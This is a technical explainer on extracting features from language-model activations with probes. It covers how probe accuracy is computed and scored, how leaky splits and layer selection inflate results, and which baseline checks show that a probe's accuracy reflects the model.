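# What accuracy means when features are extracted from a language model's internals, and what it shows about the model's self-understanding

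## What is extracted from a language model, and what an accuracy figure could show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes many long lists of numbers, which researchers can copy out and inspect. In feature extraction, researchers try to recover a property of the text or of the model's processing from these numbers, such as that a statement is true or that a country's currency is the dollar. This is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. Researchers usually report an accuracy figure with their results, and people cite these figures when they argue about what a model knows and whether it understands itself.

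*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a classifier uses layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, to predict with 94% accuracy whether a statement is true. To get such a figure, researchers collect statements that are plainly true or plainly false and run each through the model without asking it any questions. They save the numbers the model computes at one layer and, on part of the collection, train a classifier to match those numbers to the labels "true" and "false". Then they count how often the classifier is right about statements it has not seen. Changing the classifier, the layer or the set of statements can change the 94%.

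### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", which a good model should continue with "Louisiana". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" can take up information from "New" and "Orleans". Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the list at the last token alone. Any information that matters for the next word must reach that position by then, so researchers often read the numbers at that position.

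An activation is the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer for one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

A layer does not overwrite the list it receives; it adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation *h* after layer ℓ as

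*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

This running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what layer 5 writes can still be there at layer 20 even if no layer in between uses it.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that activations may encode, and most reading methods assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, the activation might be (0.5, 2.0, 1.0) at the full stop of "Quito is in Ecuador." and (0.7, −1.0, 0.5) at the full stop of "Quito is in Peru." The truth direction in this model is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products gives the reading. Ecuador's is 0 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and Peru's is 0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5,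 so a cut-off at zero labels the first sentence "true" and the second "false". A feature can be spread across several numbers, as this one is across the second and third. The same direction can also be used to change an activation. Adding 2.7 times the direction to the Peru activation raises its reading to 2.2, the same as Ecuador's. Only an experiment on the model can show whether it would then continue as if Quito were in Peru.

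Treating features as straight directions is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list features that models encode in other shapes, and conclude that the approximation holds in some settings and fails in others. They also reserve the word "feature" for structures that affect the model's behaviour, whereas Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, uses it for whatever property the classifier predicts. Belinkov's broader usage is safer here because it does not assume that the model uses the property.

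Calling a direction "truth" is an interpretation, and it can be wrong. Poulis and colleagues trained classifiers on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the classifiers separated true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly. But at layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements backwards, ranking false sentences with "not" in them above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. The early-layer classifiers seem to have found a direction whose meaning flips with the word "not". Someone who called the layer 6 direction "truth" because of its near-perfect accuracy on plain statements would therefore have misnamed the feature, even though the accuracy figure was correct.

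### Ways of reading a feature, and what counts as correct

The classifier in these examples is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a feature from activations while the language model's own weights stay fixed. A probe's reading is correct when it matches the label researchers gave the case. Accuracy depends a good deal on where in the language model they attach the probe. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) put a separate truthfulness probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. The probe on the best head, in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate, and the probes on many other heads did no better than chance.

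A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and puts its content into words. It can be trained on questions about activations whose content the researchers chose in advance. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the studied model reads an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The verbalizer gets the resulting activation and a question about how the assistant will respond, and the reference answer mentions a sense of self-assured victory. An answer is therefore correct if it agrees with what the researchers intended the activation to contain. Since two good descriptions rarely use the same words, a person or program has to judge whether they match.

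A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Because there are no labels to check the directions against, researchers instead measure how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original, or they write a description of a direction and check whether it predicts the texts on which that direction is active. An SAE can score well on the first measure and still have directions that nobody can name.

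### Extraction accuracy and the model's own accuracy

Extraction accuracy is the share of cases in which a reading method recovers the correct value of a feature from a model's activations. It differs from the model's accuracy at its own task, and Belinkov gives the two separate symbols because they are easy to confuse.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same kind of activation and tested them on the same questions. One predicted the correct option, and the other predicted the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the probe for the correct option reached 76.3%. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the difference was 0.2 points. The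 probe for the model's choice often exceeded 90% accuracy, so the activations contained information about the model's coming mistake as well as the right answer.

A probe learns from the benchmark's answer key, so some of the twenty extra points on TruthfulQA may come from patterns in that key rather than from knowledge the model failed to use. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Park and colleagues report that Llama chose it in 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%. Some of that improvement may come from the probe learning how often "undetermined" is right.

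In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) offer a cleaner case, because they trained their probe on questions that agreed with common sense and tested it on 80 that contradicted it, for instance by stipulating a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own Yes or No answers were correct between 35% and 52.5% of the time. "Correct" here means following from the prompt, so a probe for what is true of actual smokers would need the opposite labels.

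A gap of this sort can also appear in how candidate answers rank. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers in their example are correct, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities of generating each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs. A probe ranked it higher in all eight and gave its top score to "Volvo Buses", an answer the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. But that score was only 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe would have rejected every candidate. Whether the probe succeeded therefore depends on the measure used. Gekhman and colleagues chose ranking partly because a probe that classifies single answers as right or wrong may be detecting the model's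 uncertainty, and a model can represent an answer as doubtful without representing the right one.

Misses are ambiguous too. If a truth probe is wrong about 6% of statements, either the probe misread the activation or the model has those facts wrong and the probe read it correctly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria for representation, which include a philosophical version of this point, that an activation that represents something must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want researchers to test accuracy on statements the model ought to be right about. This makes a miss easier to attribute to the probe, but it leaves out contested questions, where one would most like to know what the model holds to be true.

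### Decodable, used, reportable

People use extraction accuracy to support three increasingly strong claims. The first is that the feature is decodable, meaning that some stated method can recover it from activations. The second is that the model uses the feature, and the third is that the model can report it. An imaginary case shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Ecuador. A probe at the token "Ecuador" may well recover that the country's currency is the dollar, because the model has learned this fact and the name activates it. But the model doesn't use the currency to answer this question, so it would still answer "Quito" if an experimenter erased the currency from the activation.

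Next the user asks which banknotes to pack, and the model answers "dollars". The experimenter overwrites the currency feature with the one for the euro, and the answer changes to "euros", so the model does use the feature to answer this question. With the change still in place, the experimenter asks the model which currency its internal state represents for Ecuador. If it replies "the dollar" while still advising the user to pack euros, it uses a feature that it cannot report. Without the change, the same reply would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the model can report its internal state, since anyone who knows Ecuador's currency could have given it.

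"Bring dollars" is a statement about Ecuador, not a report about the model. When Ding and Zhang find a right answer in the activations and a wrong one in the output, the model has failed to state the answer, but they did not ask it to describe its activations.

In real models, the first separation is less clean. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and removed groups of them while the model ran. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe but little in the model's output changed 6% of its True/False answers. Removing features that weighed heavily in both changed 13–27%, and removing random features changed 1%. So the probe combined features that the model relies on with features that it mostly does not.

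*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examined the step from computing to reporting by comparing a model's stated rating of whether it would know an answer with signals that researchers compute from the model, including probes. The computed signals all separated failed attempts from successful ones, though the weakest scored 0.52, where chance is 0.5. The stated rating did worse than comparable computed signals. However, the average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted failure better than any probe did, so much of what the probes picked up may have been the question's difficulty rather than anything specific to the model.

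### What "understands the feature" can mean

Saying that a model understands a feature can mean that it acts on the feature appropriately, that it can report having the feature, or that it knows how its own processing works. Different tests apply to each meaning, and none of them provides evidence about subjective experience, which is not at issue here.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) examine appropriate action under the name of conceptual understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. These observations test the extraction. An intervention, which changes the activation during a run,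 links the feature to action. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model steered conversations to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge. Before speaking of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein would also require that the readings stay consistent when someone rephrases or combines sentences, and that the same method work across subjects.

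The feature caused the model to claim to be a bridge, but the model did not report that something had pushed its activations towards bridges. To test for such a report, researchers change an activation, ask the model what it notices, and rule out easier ways to reach the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of these. A model that cannot stop writing about a topic may infer its obsession from its own last few sentences. And if researchers stimulate whatever makes a model produce the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because the stimulation makes it produce that word. A genuine report requires the model to have registered its state before putting it into words. Even an accurate description from a verbalizer does not show this, because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*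 (2026) points out, the verbalizer is a second system describing an activation that the studied model has already produced.

A model's knowledge of its own processing is harder to test, because the model can learn correct statements about itself from its training. It may call itself a transformer-based language model, for example, without inspecting anything. A better test compares the model's account of a particular decision with an independent measurement of how it decided. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which specially trained models reported how much weight they gave to each attribute of the options. Even a close match leaves doubt about whether the model inspected its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) observes that researchers estimate such weights from the model's choices, and that an outsider allowed to sample enough of those choices can learn the weights too.

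## How to compute the accuracy of a probe

Computing a probe's accuracy involves choices at every step, from labelling the texts to scoring the probe on examples it was not trained on. A single choice can change the accuracy by more than twenty percentage points.

### From labels to recorded activations

The feature needs a definition clear enough for someone to label every case. A program can label some features, for instance by working out the position in a board game from the list of moves. Others need human judgement. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance matters. The labels came from an existing dataset in which three experts judged each sentence. On governance, all three agreed on only 87% of the sentences.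 One sentence, in which a company calls itself "economically, socially and environmentally conscious", is labelled "not environmental". If a probe disagrees with a label like that, the disagreement counts as the probe's error, even if the label is wrong.

The researcher then chooses a layer and a token position. The token must come late enough for the model to have read everything the feature depends on. For example, "Quito is in Ecuador" is not yet true or false at the word "in". Instead of using only the last token, some researchers combine the numbers from all the tokens in a text into one list, taking either each number's average across tokens (mean pooling) or its highest value (max pooling). Hazenoot and colleagues found that no option was best for all three topics.

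They also put each sentence inside a fixed question, such as whether the text discusses corporate governance. On one model, the accuracy of a last-token probe ranged from 83.0% with the sentence alone to 87.8% with the best of six questions. With mean pooling, accuracy varied by only 1.6 points across the same wordings.

Mistakes in recording the activations are easy to miss. Many models are meant to receive a special token at the start of a text, and software sometimes adds it twice. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this mistake in a probe for conflicts between a prompt and the model's memorised knowledge. With the duplicate token, the probe scored 0.534 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where chance is 0.5. Removing it changed both the score and the choice of layer.

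### Splitting the data and fitting the probe

Researchers usually divide the labelled cases into three sets. They fit the probe on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as which layer to probe, and score the finished probe once on the test set. When they have few cases, they often use cross-validation instead. They split the cases into, say, five parts, fit a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

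The standard probe is a logistic regression. For an activation made up of the numbers *x*₁ to *x*_d, it computes

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* form a direction, *z* is the reading along that direction plus a constant *b*, and *p* is the probability that the feature is present. The two Quito activations in the earlier toy model had readings of 2.2 and −0.5. With *b* = 0, these give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.38 that the statement is true. A cut-off at *p* = 0.5 is the same as a cut-off at *z* = 0.

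Training finds the weights and the constant that minimise

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + (λ/2)(*w*₁² + … + *w*_d²)

where *N* is the number of training cases and *y* is a case's label, 1 or 0. The first part is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The Ecuador sentence contributes 0.11 to the sum and the Peru sentence, where the probe is less sure, 0.47. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

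The penalty matters because each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only a few hundred texts, so a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training texts is therefore almost no evidence that the activations encode the feature.

Before fitting a probe, researchers usually rescale each number in the activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models anticipate events in stories, computes the averages and standard deviations from the training data alone and reuses them on the validation and test data. It also tries five values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and keeps the one that does best on the validation data. Both steps keep the test data from influencing the probe.

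### What each score measures

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 texts and the feature is present in 50 of them. The probe correctly flags 45 of these positives and misses 5. It wrongly flags 57 of the 950 negatives and correctly rejects the other 893. These four counts make up the confusion matrix, from which most of the usual scores are calculated.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
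|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (45 + 893) / 1,000 | 93.8% | How often is the probe right? |
| Recall | 45 / 50 | 90% | What share of the positives does it find? |
| Specificity | 893 / 950 | 94% | What share of the negatives does it reject? |
| Balanced accuracy | (90% + 94%) / 2 | 92% | How often would it be right if both classes were equally common? |
| Precision | 45 / (45 + 57) | 44% | When it flags a text, how often is it right? |
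| F1 | 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 57 + 5) | 59% | How good is it at picking out positives, counting both misses and false alarms? |

A rule that labels every example negative would be 95% accurate on this test set, higher than the probe's 93.8%. But it would detect no positives, so its recall would be zero and its balanced accuracy 50%. The probe detects 90% of the positives, though more than half of the examples it flags are negative.

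Precision depends heavily on how common the feature is. With the same recall and specificity on 500 positives and 500 negatives, the probe would find 450 positives and raise 30 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. If only one text in a thousand had the feature, fewer than 2% of the probe's flags would be correct. Anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm should therefore calculate its precision using how often they expect the feature to occur in use.

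Many test sets hide this problem because they are half positive and half negative, which makes accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), for example, uses one correct and one wrong version of each medical fact.

Unlike all the metrics in the table, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC cannot be computed from the table because it requires the probe's score for each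 example.

A probe can rank cases almost perfectly and still misclassify many of them. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained truth probes on three open models. On simple artificial statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 93.3%. Nearly every true statement scored above nearly every false one, but the cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

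Moving the cut-off after looking at the test labels would make such a probe look better than it is. Hazenoot and colleagues measured this effect for another of their reading methods, which compares activations with concept vectors. Choosing the cut-off on the test data raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points and a maximum of 3.8. In one case it raised F1 by 25 points.

The precision of these scores is limited by the size of the test set. For an accuracy *a* on *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). An accuracy of 93.8% on 1,000 cases therefore has a margin of 1.5 points either way. Recall is computed from only 50 positives, so its margin is about 8 points, and the margin for balanced accuracy is about 4.

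The formula understates the uncertainty when cases come in groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) has several answers to each question, which are not independent, so it uses a bootstrap on whole questions. It draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. It does this many times and reports the range that covers 95% of the results.

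### A governance probe on Gemma 4

Hazenoot and colleagues report all the main scores for Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model with 31 billion parameters that Google released in 2026. They trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500. Instead of choosing one layer, they fitted a linear classifier to each of 59 layers and used a logistic regression to combine the 59 outputs. For governance, with max pooling, the results were:

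| Score | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 83.0–89.0% |
| AUROC | 0.914 | 0.885–0.941 |
| Precision | 72.1% | 64.2–80.0% |
| Recall | 71.0% | 63.0–78.8% |
| F1 | 71.5% | 64.8–77.6% |

These figures imply that the probe found 88 of 124 governance sentences, missed 36 and raised 34 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was 81%. The probe's 86% accuracy is a real improvement on the 75.2% it would have scored by always answering "no", but a reader could hardly tell from it that the probe missed almost three in ten governance sentences.

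When Hazenoot and colleagues asked Gemma directly whether each sentence concerned governance, its answers were 75.6% accurate, hardly better than always saying "no". Yet the probabilities it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.834, so the model ranked the sentences fairly well. But it said "yes" too readily, and about half of its "yes" answers were wrong. The probe had the advantage of 1,000 labelled examples from which to learn what the annotators counted as governance. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs was nearly as accurate as the probe, at 85.6% against 86.1% when both were cross-validated on all 2,000 sentences.

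### Splits that leak

A test of a probe is fair only if the test cases differ from the training cases in the respect the probe is supposed to generalize across. Suppose a dataset has several questions about each of many scientists, and the probe has to predict whether a model answered each question correctly. A random split puts questions about Marie Curie in both the training and the test set. The probe can then score well by learning that the model does well on questions about Curie, without finding any general sign of correctness.

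In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this on a dataset of that kind, using a probe modelled on Aiersilan's and Llama as the studied model. The probe's AUROC was 0.904 with a random split. When all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split, it fell to 0.765 according to their table, or 0.730 according to their text. The comparison also switched from single test sets to cross-validation, which could account for some of the drop. But the same switch changed the AUROC of their own detection method, which removes keywords from the question and measures how the answer shifts, by only about 0.01. Most of the probe's drop therefore probably came from no longer having the same people in both the training and test sets.

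Words, as well as people, can leak between the training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed the vectors that Pythia-160M, a small open model, stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. In a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set. Keeping all variants of a word in the same set lowered the median balanced accuracy across categories from 0.874 to 0.841. One category's accuracy fell to 0.500, which is chance, so the probe had learned nothing about that category beyond the particular words.

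Sentence templates cause the same problem. If every statement has the form "The city of X is in Y", a random split tests the probe on new cities but not on new wording. Poulis and colleagues tested negated sentences and found a weakness that such a split would have hidden.

Leakage can also push a score below chance. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with a conflict and one without. After a random split, many test prompts had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. The probe tended to give a test prompt the label of its near-copy, and its accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%. When both prompts of each pair were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 56%.

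*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports two errors in measuring how well probes could predict, from activations, which of two replies people preferred. One error raised the measured accuracy and the other lowered it. The first probe received the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the replies swapped and the label reversed, so if the probe had fitted one version, it was automatically right about the other. It reached 84.5% accuracy with these swapped copies in the test set. The second probe scored each reply separately. For three quarters of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, and its accuracy was 21.75%.

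The remedy is to split the data by the unit that generated the cases, such as the person, the question or the pair, and then check that no unit appears in both the training and test sets. Aiersilan's data also mostly consist of pairs, each with a true and a false answer to the same question. The split balanced the classes but did not keep these pairs together, so the reported AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 could be too high or too low.

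### Choosing the layer

Picking the layer with the best test score inflates the result even if no case leaks. If a model has 32 layers and the probe on each has a true accuracy of 80%, each accuracy measured on 100 test cases will typically be off by about 4 points by chance. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 88% on average. In real models, neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors, so the inflation is smaller.

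Choosing a probe's layer by its test score can make the reported accuracy too high, by an amount that varies a lot. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and found that the best test score was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task, than the score from a layer chosen on other data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings rather than language, found that choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered scores by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output when chosen on test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. Choosing the layer on test data can therefore also produce a false finding about where a feature is.

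Test data should play no part in choosing the layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, keeping each pair in the same fold. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) picks the layer with the best validation AUROC, but considers only layers whose results on a test set were statistically significant, so test data still affects the choice.

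When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, researchers can use nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside one part of the data for testing, and an inner loop chooses the settings using only the rest. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared this with ordinary cross-validation at a fixed setting. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation, a difference well within the variation between parts of the data.

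The same rule applies to every other setting, including the token position, λ and the wording around the text. Hazenoot and colleagues compared wordings on all 2,000 sentences during development and acknowledge that this makes their cross-validated scores somewhat optimistic. Aiersilan chose the best layer using the same AUROC that the paper reports, computed on test sets of about 80 cases. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how the score changes across layers and repeating the experiment with different random seeds and splits, so that a high score due to chance is easier to spot.

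### How the choice of labels can decide the result

The best-known example of a misleading low score comes from a model that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Discs change colour when the opponent traps them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's predicted moves were illegal. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the model represented the state of the board internally.

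Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would have been right 53% of the time. A linear probe reached at most 79.6% accuracy, not far above the 71–73% it reached on an untrained copy of the network. A non-linear probe reached 98.3%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

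*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the current player's discs and the opponent's. The table gives each paper's best accuracy at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
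| Linear | black / white / empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black / white / empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine / yours / empty | – | 99.6% |

This is because the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn. If the model has a direction for "mine", that direction indicates black on half the moves and white on the other half. A linear probe for "black" needs one direction that works on every move, and this model does not seem to have one. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up 53% of the total. If it recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the rest, its accuracy would be 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%, which is close to what the linear colour probes achieved.

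Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict which discs had just changed colour. Few discs change colour on any one move, so they reported the probe's F1, which was 97.1%, instead of its accuracy.

The low scores for "black" and "white" correctly showed that a linear probe could not read those two labels from the activations, but the activations represented the same board in another form. A low score can also result from the wrong layer or token position, too few training cases, or a bug such as the doubled start token. Belinkov quotes early probing papers that took low accuracy to mean that a model did not represent a property, and Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probes. A negative result is more convincing if the researchers have tried several labels and layers and the same procedure succeeds on a feature they know is present.

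### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can only add up the numbers in an activation with fixed weights. Non-linear probes are usually small multilayer perceptrons. The one in Li and colleagues' study computes

*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

Here *W*₂ turns the activation *x* into a new list of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ combines what remains into one score per label. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. ReLU lets the probe interpret one number differently depending on another. In Othello, for example, it can combine "mine" with whose turn it is to work out "black".

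A high score from a linear probe means that a single direction, or one per label, is enough to read the feature. This matters because the model's own attention and MLP steps also begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, so later layers can easily read a feature in this form. A high score from a non-linear probe means that the feature can be computed from the activation, but the probe may be doing part of that computation itself. In principle, a large enough probe could work out the board position in a game even if the activation stored only the list of moves.

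Li and colleagues had some protection against this, because their non-linear probe could not simply reconstruct the board from traces of the moves. On the untrained network, it was still wrong on about a quarter of the squares, hardly better than the linear probe. Comparisons with an untrained network matter more as probes become more complex. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to follow any algorithm the researcher chooses.

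Researchers disagree about whether to use simple or complex probes. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains about a feature. Others favour simple probes because they are less able to memorise their training data. The two sides are measuring different things. Someone checking whether activations leak private information should use a powerful probe, since an attacker could use one too. A linear probe is more informative about how the model itself represents a feature. Voita and Titov, also cited by Belinkov, address both concerns by measuring the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure favours probes that are both accurate and simple.

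For truth, linear and nonlinear probes often perform about equally well. Aiersilan compared linear probes with perceptrons with two hidden layers, on three models and four datasets. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations. Accuracy differed more. On the artificial statements, Llama's accuracy was 93.3% with the linear probe and 98.8% with the perceptron. On TruthfulQA, the linear probe was slightly more accurate for Llama, and the perceptron was for the other two models. With about 80 test cases per split, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

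When a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds, Barez and colleagues advise checking the result carefully before drawing conclusions. One such check, based on the Othello work, is to look for a related label that a linear probe can predict. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with the same kind of probe that had failed earlier, because they had a better guess about what the model was tracking.

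## How to check that a probe's accuracy comes from the model

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the language model has learned. One label may be far more common than the others, the label may be predictable from the words of the text alone, or the probe may have memorised its training cases. To test these explanations, researchers change one thing, such as the probe's input, its labels or the language model's weights, then train the same kind of probe again and compare the scores. The checks below run roughly from least to most demanding.

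### Simpler predictors

One easy check is to compare the probe's score with the score from always guessing the most common label, which shows how much comes from label frequencies alone. The governance probe on Gemma, for example, scored 86%, but always answering "no" would have scored 75%.

The text-only baseline is the score that a classifier reaches from the input text, without the studied model's activations. Comparing the probe with this baseline tests whether the probe only picks up something obvious in the text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model wrote any code, whether the code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, while a classifier given only the prompt's length reached 0.657. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with length, the probe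 still reached 0.842, so prompt length explains little of this result. But length is a weak baseline, and a classifier that uses the words themselves can do much better. On the governance sentences, a classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probe.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the best score from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score from the full input. The probe's result then becomes

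share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that had to estimate an effect from several studies of it, given each study's result and margin of error. The probe predicted the total weight the studies should get, which depends on how much the true effect varies between studies, something the model had to infer. The probe's score was R², the share of the target's variance that it explained. On a new kind of data, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so the score fell because the new data contained less information about the total weight, not because the model had lost track of it.

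Garg also computed text-only floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent: geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up, but for others the text alone largely explained the probes' accuracy.

### The first layer and an untrained copy

Before a language model's first layer runs, the list of numbers at each position represents only the token at that position. If a probe does as well on these starting lists as it does at layer 20, its score does not depend on anything the layers computed. For a feature of a whole sentence, researchers should average the starting lists over all the tokens, because the last token is often a full stop, whose starting list is the same in every sentence.

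An untrained copy of the model has the same architecture but random weights. It still moves information between positions, so a probe can pick up some context from it. Comparing probe accuracy on the trained model and the untrained copy shows whether the architecture makes the feature readable even before the model is trained.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) ran both checks on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their untrained version kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. The table gives probe accuracy on four tasks.

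| Feature | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Relation in meaning between two words | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For parts of speech, the trained layer improves on the word vectors by 6.5 points, but a random layer provides 4.4 of those points, so most of the improvement needs no training. For phrase types, the random layer provides only 1.7 of 10.5 points. This is much better evidence that ELMo learned something about phrases, even though parts of speech look like the stronger case in the last column.

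### Arbitrary labels

These comparisons change what the probe reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, change the labels instead, to find out how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe can label "walk" a verb because it has learned which tag goes with that word, without detecting the word's role in the sentence. A control task measures how well the probe can learn such a list when the list is meaningless:

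1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data. "Walk" might become an adverb.
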